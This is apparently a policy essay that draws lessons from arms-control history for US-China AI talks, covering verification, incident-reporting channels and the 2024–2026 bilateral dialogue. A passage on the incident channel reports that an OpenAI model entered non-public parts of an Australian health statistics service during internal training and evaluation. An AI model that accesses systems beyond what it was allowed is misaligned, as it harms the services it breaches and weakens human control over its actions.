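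Efforts to add inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft partly because it feared inspections would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its defensive research. It also argued that the proposed inspections would not catch a country determined to cheat. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much the same equipment, so weak inspections might have exposed honest companies' secrets while missing a hidden weapons programme.

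### What a cheat could have won

All these agreements had weak checking by the standards of the later missile treaties, but a violation would have brought very different rewards.

| Agreement | What secret cheating could win | How the other side would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Knowledge about very large bombs | Radioactive debris, within days |
| Incidents at Sea | A brief advantage over one ship | Its crew would see it |
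| 1991 initiatives | Extra short-range weapons, beside a large long-range arsenal | Intelligence, with wide uncertainty |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A weapon the other side had given up | Accidents and defectors, after years |

Under the test ban, a country that cheated could gain little and would soon be caught. The United States still prepared for a Soviet violation, because the end of the moratorium had surprised it. For about a decade it kept the equipment to resume atmospheric tests, and officials aimed to be able to test a bomb of 50 to 100 megatons within 90 days of an order. That preparation shortened any head start from cheating. It also let the weapons laboratories continue work that the treaty was supposed to end.

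At sea, both sides could see violations immediately and retaliate the next day, so they needed no inspectors. The 1991 initiatives were harder to check, but hiding thousands of artillery shells would not have protected either country from retaliation by the other's long-range missiles. The uncertainty became a bigger problem later, when Washington wanted a treaty to include tactical weapons and had no agreed figure to start from.

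Cheating on the germ-weapons ban was hard to detect and potentially valuable, but it did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, since a country attacked with germ weapons could have answered with nuclear ones. That is one reason the United States could give up germ weapons without demanding inspections. The cheating still did harm, including the deaths in Sverdlovsk, a large number of scientists with dangerous skills when the Soviet Union collapsed, and lasting distrust of promises that nobody can check.

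The United States and China could therefore accept light checking of an AI agreement if violations would be obvious, as with a rule about publicly released models, or would bring little benefit, as with a promise to report accidents. A ban on training more capable models would be closer to the germ-weapons ban, because a forbidden project could look like ordinary commercial work from outside. Leaving it unchecked might also be more dangerous than leaving the germ-weapons ban unchecked. Nuclear weapons limited what the Soviet Union could gain from its secret laboratories, but nobody knows whether they would limit what a country could gain from a secret lead in AI.

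## Comparisons across many arms agreements

The Soviet Union complied with the 1963 test ban but violated the 1972 biological weapons ban from the start, so studying only one of them would give a misleading picture of arms control. Studying many agreements helps, but governments tend to sign agreements that suit them.

### Why good compliance proves little

Governments avoid treaties they expect to break, so high compliance may mean only that they agreed to do what they already intended. In a 1996 article on compliance, Downs and colleagues illustrate this selection problem with a school board that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. A board member counts the mistakes at concerts, hears no more than in a district that still rehearses, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

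A better measure is depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The SALT agreements were shallow by this measure. SALT II would have let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads rise by 40 per cent by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. The later treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut long-range ones look much deeper, although the Soviet collapse makes their depth hard to judge.

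Deeper agreements also need more enforcement. Downs and colleagues show this with two imaginary countries that both charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. Threatening to restore the old tariffs for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent. No punishment, even a permanent one, can protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement.

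Some agreements nevertheless make people do what they would rather avoid. From 1954 international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limit many times over. In 1978 governments instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Owners lost cargo space and paid for the equipment, yet nearly all complied. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship without them, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Selection doesn't explain this well, because the owners had strong reasons not to comply. However, ports have power over shipping companies that no one has over the United States or China. The case is therefore better evidence that governments can make their own AI companies keep an agreement than that the governments themselves will keep it.

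Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. Governments have the most reason to negotiate when an arms race is speeding up, so arsenals may keep growing after they sign even if the treaty slows the growth.

### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevent bombs?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear plants. The treaty is easy to leave, but in its first 50 years only North Korea withdrew, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*.

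That record has the same weakness as the orchestra's. A country that never wanted a bomb could join without giving anything up. Another might have wanted one but joined because its allies pressed it to, or because it hoped for help with nuclear power. Both appear in the data as members without bombs. A companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, lists 13 statistical studies of the treaty. Six linked it to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

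Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to make a fairer comparison in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Their method had three steps:

1. They estimated how likely each country was to have joined the treaty in each year, given its circumstances.
2. They paired cases that looked very similar, except that one country was a member that year and the other was not.
3. They compared how often the members and non-members in these pairs pursued nuclear weapons.

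Countries outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for countries in it. If the treaty caused the whole difference, it cut the chance by more than four-fifths.

Pairing can only account for what researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants a bomb tries to hide it. The dates of secret programmes are also uncertain, and few countries have ever had one. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. A smaller one could still have exaggerated the treaty's effect. Even if hidden motives explain half the difference, the treaty still cut the yearly chance of a weapons programme by about 40 per cent.

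This is the best statistical evidence that an arms agreement changed what countries did. The treaty was meant to stop a weapon from spreading to new countries, which both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prevent, and it did not limit their own arsenals. It therefore gives some hope that an agreement could keep dangerous AI from third parties, but offers little evidence about whether two leading countries would restrain each other.

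### Why rivals seldom reach a deal

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count is generous, because it includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why there are so few agreements when weapons are so expensive. They argue that the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because a country could end that fear by letting its rival inspect any site it wanted.

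Their model has two countries. One might arm, and the other watches it. Each round has four steps:

1. The watching country offers a settlement of their disputes, or takes a costly step such as an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own.
2. If it makes an offer, the other country decides whether to admit inspectors, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt costs money and may fail.
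4. A successful attempt becomes public. The watching country may or may not detect an unsuccessful one.

In an arms control deal, the watching country offers better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one round, and *d* the chance of detecting an attempt that fails. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, cheating doesn't pay if

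(*a* + (1 − *a*)*d*) × value of the deal ≥ *a* × gain from arming − cost of the attempt

The value of the deal is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Suppose it is 10, the gain from arming is 30 and an attempt costs 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the right-hand side is 2, and a detection rate of 11 per cent is enough. At a 20 per cent chance, the right-hand side is 5 and the required rate rises to 37.5 per cent. If a cheat can develop a technology twice as fast, the required detection rate may therefore more than triple.

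If spies and satellites can detect cheating at the required rate, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise they need inspectors, who raise the detection rate, *d*, but also reveal secrets. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, inspections must be extensive enough to deter cheating but limited enough not to invite an attack. If deterrence requires a 40 per cent detection rate, but inspections that achieve 30 per cent already reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, no level of inspection satisfies both countries.

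In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is possible no matter how tempting cheating is, provided inspections reveal nothing except compliance. Perfect inspectors would expose cheating at once, and the watching country would be no worse off than if it had never signed. That is too optimistic for an AI pause. Only one country in the main model gives up arms, so the other never faces the delay in restarting that does so much damage in Gan's model. Coe and Vaynman find in an appendix that their main results hold when both countries can arm. They also treat the cost of inspectors as negligible, whereas Gan's results depend on it.

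### Three tests of the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman test their explanation on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet kept obstructing inspectors. It mostly obstructed them at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so thorough inspections might have helped his enemies to kill him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

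Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war if inspections had not endangered Saddam. The claim about inspections is convincing, but it is less certain that Iraq would have avoided the war, because a government that already wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to invade.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count, but not armies or aircraft. A factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so limits on either would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it wanted to hide this from France. France was relying on a British promise to help defend it against Germany, and inspections would have shown that Britain could hardly keep that promise.

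The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached SALT I in 1972, after better satellites had made inspectors unnecessary. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in the early 1980s, when the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites, and the 1987 treaty instead let inspectors watch a single missile factory. A sensor there showed whether a missile leaving the gates was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets.

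The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented. Politics also changed between the failed talks and the successful ones, so the trade-off was probably one of several reasons for the different outcomes.

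### When politics opens a window

Vaynman (2026) combines statistics on many agreements with case studies, including those of India and Pakistan and of Israel and Egypt. She finds that agreements become more likely when domestic upheaval in one country, such as a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or mass unrest, makes others less sure how it will behave. Even a new leader who is no friendlier can have this effect, because the possibility of change makes an offer worth considering.

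The kind of agreement that follows depends on what the other country believed before. Countries that trusted each other may have relied on an informal understanding. When they begin to doubt each other, they write it down and add light monitoring, such as reports on their own forces. Vaynman calls this hedging. Countries that expected to be cheated had no agreement. When they become less sure they would be cheated, they have a reason to try one, but only with intrusive inspections. Vaynman calls this risking.

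The next table illustrates both routes with invented numbers. A country gains 4 if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the country loses 6 without monitoring, 4 with light monitoring and 1 with heavy monitoring. Light monitoring itself lowers the country's payoff by 0.2, and heavy monitoring lowers it by 1. Having no agreement is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival cheats | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Heavy monitoring | Best choice |
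|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 | Informal understanding |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | Lightly monitored agreement |
| 50% | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | Heavily monitored agreement |
| 90% | −5.0 | −3.4 | −1.5 | No agreement |

Hedging is a move from the first row to the second, and risking is a move from the last row to the third.

The United States and the Soviet Union each took a risk in agreeing to the 1987 missile treaty. That September, Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles after a scandal and his party's midterm defeat. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped bring about the treaty.

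Upheaval can also end agreements, as it did in Japan in the 1930s. Vaynman's count also includes disarmament after defeat, when the winner imposes both the upheaval and the agreement. We can learn little from such cases about bargains between undefeated rivals. If Vaynman is right, though, a change of government in Washington or Beijing could be a good time to propose limits on AI, even if neither side trusts the other. This route would be risky because each side suspects the other of wanting to win, and it would require the intrusive inspections that the trade-off makes hardest to accept.

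### Technology that looks civilian

Whether inspections are acceptable depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 military technologies (29 cases, because some changed over time) on two scales. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, judging by appearance, development, deployment and how quickly one can be converted to the other. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and a closer look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

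| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Limits are easiest to agree. | Warships, aircraft, tanks. Countries rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors can go. |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons. Limits often need intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953. Almost no limits exist. |

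Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". Its only agreement is the unchecked Biological Weapons Convention.

Space technology moved into the dead zone. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit and relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. By the late 1970s satellites had many military and commercial uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The two sides tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered civilian. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions could reveal too much.

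Vaynman and Volpe also place AI in the dead zone, because a military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and both armed forces and companies are putting AI into almost everything. They expect controls on military AI to fail for these reasons, even if governments come to want them.

This forecast is by analogy, because AI is not one of the study's 24 technologies, which exclude anything that only improves other weapons. The dead zone also contains just five cases. The forecast is about limits on military uses, whereas a limit on all training runs above a certain size would cover civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the years between the wars, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles instead of only tanks, but they note that the loss to the civilian economy might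 have been too great. A cap on AI training would have the same drawback, and inspectors might still see valuable secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of technology. A rule against AI-assisted attacks on power grids, for example, would not require anyone to inspect a model. But a country could respond to a violation only after the damage was done, so such rules are unsuitable for a danger that might be irreversible.

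### The case that arms control works only when nobody needs it

In his 1992 book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*, the strategist Colin Gray argued that the hostility that makes countries want arms control also prevents it. Once the hostility fades, he argued, agreement is easy but no longer matters.

Dodge (2026) updates the argument in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. She adds that democracies keep treaties, while authoritarian governments use them to restrain their rivals and ignore them when convenient. Democratic leaders, she argues, are slow to admit violations because they have told voters that the treaty made them safer. Dodge concludes that the United States would probably be more secure without arms control treaties of the kind it has usually signed.

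Much of the evidence fits this account. Arms agreements are rare, SALT imposed only shallow limits, and the deepest cuts came as the Cold War was ending. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all cheated on important commitments.

But hostility doesn't decide everything, since two rivals can agree to limit one weapon while failing to limit another. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II on missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. Between the world wars, the governments that limited battleships failed to limit aircraft. In each pair of talks, political relations were the same, but one weapon was much easier to check than the other. Vaynman's research also suggests that some agreements begin before anyone can be sure that relations have improved.

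A follower of Gray could answer that SALT II was too shallow to matter. That may be true, but the argument becomes circular if it counts every agreement as unimportant just because rivals managed to sign it. The NPT is harder to dismiss, since it seems to have reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which mattered a great deal. But it mostly restrained countries weaker than the two that promoted it, so Gray could still be right about agreements between equals. If his argument holds for AI, Washington and Beijing will agree to give up only things that neither wanted to do anyway.

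Dodge's claim about cheating is also partly right, but her method has the opposite selection problem. She searches a century of cases for recurring American mistakes, and this cannot show how often treaties worked or what rivals would have built without them. Democracies also don't always follow treaties to the letter. Downs and colleagues point out that the American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, when the Washington treaty allowed 33,000. The United States argued that another clause permitted the difference.

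Dodge's practical advice is useful even to people who reject her conclusion. She wants a separate team of critics to examine every negotiation, and she wants Congress to ask in advance which violations are likely and how the government would respond to each. A government that has already chosen its response would lose less time arguing about it, which matters most when there is little time to respond.

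## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions. They announced these steps in separate statements and interviews. They had no treaty, and no inspectors or penalties to enforce the steps. Neither government had promised the other to train a smaller model, buy fewer chips or delay a release.

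### Geneva and Lima

The United States and China held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to hold them. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department spoke for the United States, and the head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. American officials told reporters beforehand that they expected no concrete results and would not negotiate over export controls.

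Each government then published its own account, and both called the talks constructive. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said that they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Each side used the meeting partly to state a complaint that the other did not intend to resolve. Officials discussed a second round that August, but it never took place.

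Biden and Xi got further on the narrow question of AI in nuclear launch decisions. At a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published almost the same wording, which is unusual for their statements on AI. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment, and an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match it. The United States therefore made no new concession, and no one has shown that China was planning to let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons.

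The promise covers only the final decision. Either country could still use AI to interpret satellite warnings, choose targets or recommend a launch, and a president with five minutes to accept or reject a recommendation might have little real control. Neither country can check the other's command system, but breaking the promise would usually bring little benefit, because few leaders want to give up their own authority. The exception is a country that fears a first strike would kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to pass on a launch order in that situation, though it seems to have kept a few officers in the chain of command.

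### Twenty-eight months between sessions

Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, his government refused to sign a statement on AI that China and dozens of other countries signed at a summit in Paris. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, they mainly discussed trade, although China's account of the meeting listed AI as one area with good prospects for cooperation.

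AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and the two governments agreed to start a dialogue. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI-related risks among the results of the year's first two summits, along with a plan for tariff cuts and a trade truce until 10 January 2027.

Officials first met for this dialogue in September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. They met during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges in the usual diplomatic terms, as candid, in-depth and constructive. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials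 meeting in New York discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

Twenty-eight months had passed since Geneva. At the rate Epoch AI has measured, the best models gain about 33 points on its capability index in that time. That is about four times the gap it found in May 2026 between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese.

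The negotiators had also changed. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks. In 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for the incident channel, and China's commerce ministry reported on that year's talks. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

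Trade officials meet often and have their presidents' attention, which the Geneva delegations lacked. But they have less experience with weapons and military crises, and tying AI to trade means a tariff dispute could end talks on both.

### One agreement, two vocabularies

The day before his Washington meeting with Xi ended in an agreement, Trump still said he expected no moves towards guardrails, Political Wire reports. The two governments then announced a permanent dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House published the American version in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next table compares its terms with the Chinese government's, both as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

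| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text and the state news agency's report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026), use "AI" throughout. If the American term covers all AI, the two sides differ only in wording. The difference could cause trouble if American officials used the channel only for the most capable models while Chinese officials expected to hear about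 any system that failed badly.

In both texts the governments promise to exchange views, which commits them only to attending a meeting. Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary listed neither topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The topics may have been American hopes for the agenda, or Beijing may have accepted them but preferred not to publicise them.

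By 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the next exchange. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and officials may count the conversation there as the exchange they had promised. There seems to be no public report of a separate session in November.

In September, the two militaries made a related promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and crisis prevention, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's one-page statement gave few details.

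### What an alert would do

Bessent described the incident channel as a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. If the channel works, a government that sees foreign software attacking its networks could learn within hours that a test had gone wrong, making it less likely to mistake the accident for a deliberate attack.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as serious, and a recent case mentioned by EconoTimes shows how hard this is to define. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had to decide whether to report the intrusion, which apparently did little damage but which Beijing might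 have discovered itself and mistaken for spying.

A low threshold would produce many alerts about trivial faults, and officials might stop reading them carefully. If the threshold were high, alerts would be rare, and the officials who received the first real one would never have handled one before. The navies that signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement avoided this problem partly by reviewing ordinary incidents every year, so officers knew one another before a serious one happened.

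The value of an alert depends on how reliably each government sends one. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose software from an American laboratory breaks into a Chinese power company, and Beijing at first sees a 30 per cent chance that the attack is deliberate. It expects Washington to send an alert after 80 per cent of accidents, but also after 40 per cent of deliberate attacks, to make them look accidental.

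- If an alert arrives, the odds of a deliberate attack fall from 3:7 to 12:56, or about 18 per cent.
- If no alert arrives, they rise to 18:14, or about 56 per cent.

Once both sides rely on the channel, each will also draw conclusions from silence, and a late warning could make a crisis worse than having no channel would. If Washington reported only 40 per cent of accidents, an alert wouldn't help Beijing tell an accident from an attack, because an alert would be just as likely after an attack.

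That reliability depends on companies, since a government can't report an accident it hasn't heard about. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and the reports go to the state rather than to the president. Fifteen days is too slow for a channel meant to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. A company may also hesitate to tell its government about an embarrassing failure if the government will then tell Beijing.

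Open-weight models also make it harder to assign responsibility for an incident. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, no Chinese operator is involved, and Beijing may know less about the attack than the hospital does. Bessent has complained that hackers use "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, so Washington probably wants such cases covered, but Beijing has no obvious reason to accept responsibility for software that anyone can download.

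The governments have also not said who will staff the channel or what the side receiving an alert must do. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries need shared criteria for giving notice and a shared understanding of how to respond. Otherwise one of them could still misread a technical fault as an attack. The receiving government might reasonably want to know whether the model is still running, whether the developer can stop it, and what it was trying to do. The sender may refuse to answer because doing so could reveal the model's capabilities or how to exploit its weaknesses.

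China has been slow to answer its military hotlines, and it might also be slow to respond after an AI accident. But it seems to have little to gain from leaving such an accident unexplained, especially one of its own.

### The minimum that nobody defined

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, treats the "minimum guardrails" that Trump described afterwards as an agreement between the two presidents. Other outlets stressed their differences. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules he thought could constrain AI, while Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on safety. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also describes contrasting approaches.

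These accounts are compatible if Trump dislikes worldwide rules but would accept a few understandings with Xi alone. Still, Trump mentioned an agreement on guardrails in an interview without defining it, which gives neither side anything to comply with. His remark is better evidence of a change in his tone since September than of a new commitment. The change in tone may partly reflect American politics, because Trump's party lost control of Congress between September and the interview.

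The military understanding that Bessent announced the next day is more specific, but he gave two versions of it in one sentence. The first requires humans to "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second bars AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions". The difference matters for existing weapons, such as the guns on some warships that can fire on incoming missiles without waiting for a person to approve each shot, which would take too long. The first version seems to forbid this, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement. The second allows it, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major action.

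Even the stricter version leaves a lot open. If a commander orders an attack by 500 drones and software picks every target, a human was still involved. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and American officials could probably argue that this already satisfies either version. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice. Compliance would also be difficult to check, because the only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be in their code.

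The understanding extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other major operations, and from Biden's presidency to Trump's. Trump discarded most of Biden's AI policy but repeated one of its few results with China, which suggests that both countries have a lasting interest in it.

The presidents met even though the US Commerce Department had announced its new limits on China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres three days earlier. The agreement does not cover competition between the two countries, and Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne.

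### How analysts read the talks

Supporters of the September agreement valued it mainly for what it might lead to. Some analysts ranked the AI dialogue above the tariff truce in long-term importance, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". At present that stability depends heavily on Trump and Xi, who speak warmly of each other. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, which gives little assurance about relations under their successors.

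One test of Wang's hope is whether officials meet regularly between summits and keep doing so when relations sour. So far, the evidence that they will is weak. They attached their first session to trade talks and had still not announced a date for the second two weeks before it was due.

Other analysts expect small steps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even that. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings discussion with a similarly modest aim. Chan's suggestion fits the models of close races, in which sharing safety methods is less dangerous than revealing who is ahead.

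George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust. Progress on farm trade may build trust between the presidents, but it is less clear that it would make either government more willing to believe the other's account of what happens inside its data centres.

The sceptical analysts CNA quoted after Shenzhen pointed to the chip rules, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington. Any of these could disrupt the AI talks even without a dispute about AI. The next test is a summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again less than a month before the trade truce runs out.

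### Promises made without the rival

Each country has also worked on AI safety in settings that exclude the other. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is with American companies and places no duty on Chinese developers. A domestic accord could still help a future agreement with China, because a president who already has commitments from American laboratories can more credibly promise Beijing that those laboratories will keep them. But unless Chinese companies accept similar commitments, it could also feed the complaint that Americans are restricting only themselves.

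On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

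The Paris Call may still affect the race slightly, because some leading American developers have accepted a duty to report incidents, although their government has not accepted it for them. The call does not reduce their fear of Chinese rivals. Google and Meta did not sign, so any signatory that tests for longer because of the call also risks falling behind American rivals.

The United States has signed a separate declaration on AI with nine other countries. Asked on 16 November whether this would affect the Shenzhen meeting, Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines or form exclusive small circles in AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). Mao did not threaten to cancel anything. The bilateral dialogue is one of the few settings that both countries currently accept, since China favours the United Nations and the United States prefers agreements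 among allies or directly with Xi.

### No visible effect on the pace

There is no public evidence that these talks have slowed frontier AI development in either country. No developer is known to have delayed a model because of them, and no government has changed a budget or a rule in response. The agreements do not limit any part of development, so they have not pushed competition into unrestricted areas either.

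Any effect would be hard to detect this early. Early December is only ten weeks after the September announcement, and at Epoch AI's rate the best models gain about 2.7 points in that time. If the agreement had slowed progress by a tenth, the difference would be about 0.3 points, far too small to notice when scores jump with each new model release. The lack of a measured effect is therefore only weak evidence that the agreement had none. A stronger reason to doubt that it had an effect is that nobody agreed to do anything that would slow development.

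The other gains are real but small so far. The two governments have given officials a reason to meet, agreed in principle to explain accidents, and repeated, under a second American president, a promise about human control. The public doesn't know whether the channel has carried any alerts, and a government that had received one might well keep it secret.

Testing before release is the item on Bessent's agenda that comes closest to affecting the pace of AI development. If both governments required their developers to pass similar tests, each would have less reason to fear that the other's developers were saving time by skipping them. For now, Bessent expects the two governments only to compare testing methods.

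## How well compliance could be checked

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want to check that the other was using its declared data centres only as stated and had no undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts this two-part approach from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material. Like nuclear material, AI chips are physical, hard to make and possible to count. But the same chip can run an existing model for customers one day and train a new model the next without being moved, so inspectors learn less from counting chips than from counting warheads.

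### What each kind of evidence can show

The ratings in this table are rough.

| What an agreement limits | Satellites and power data | Customs and company records | Inspectors | Devices in or near the chips | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Good | Good | Good | Not needed | Useful for hidden sites |
| Chip stocks | Weak | Good, except for smuggled chips | Good at declared sites | Could confirm where chips are | Useful |
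| Large training runs | Some | Weak | Weak without devices | Potentially very good | Good if many people know |
| Content of training | None | Weak | Weak without devices | Potentially good | Good |
| Better algorithms | None | Weak | Weak | Weak | The main source |
| Military use | Weak | Weak | Seldom acceptable | Possible in data centres, hard in weapons | Weak |

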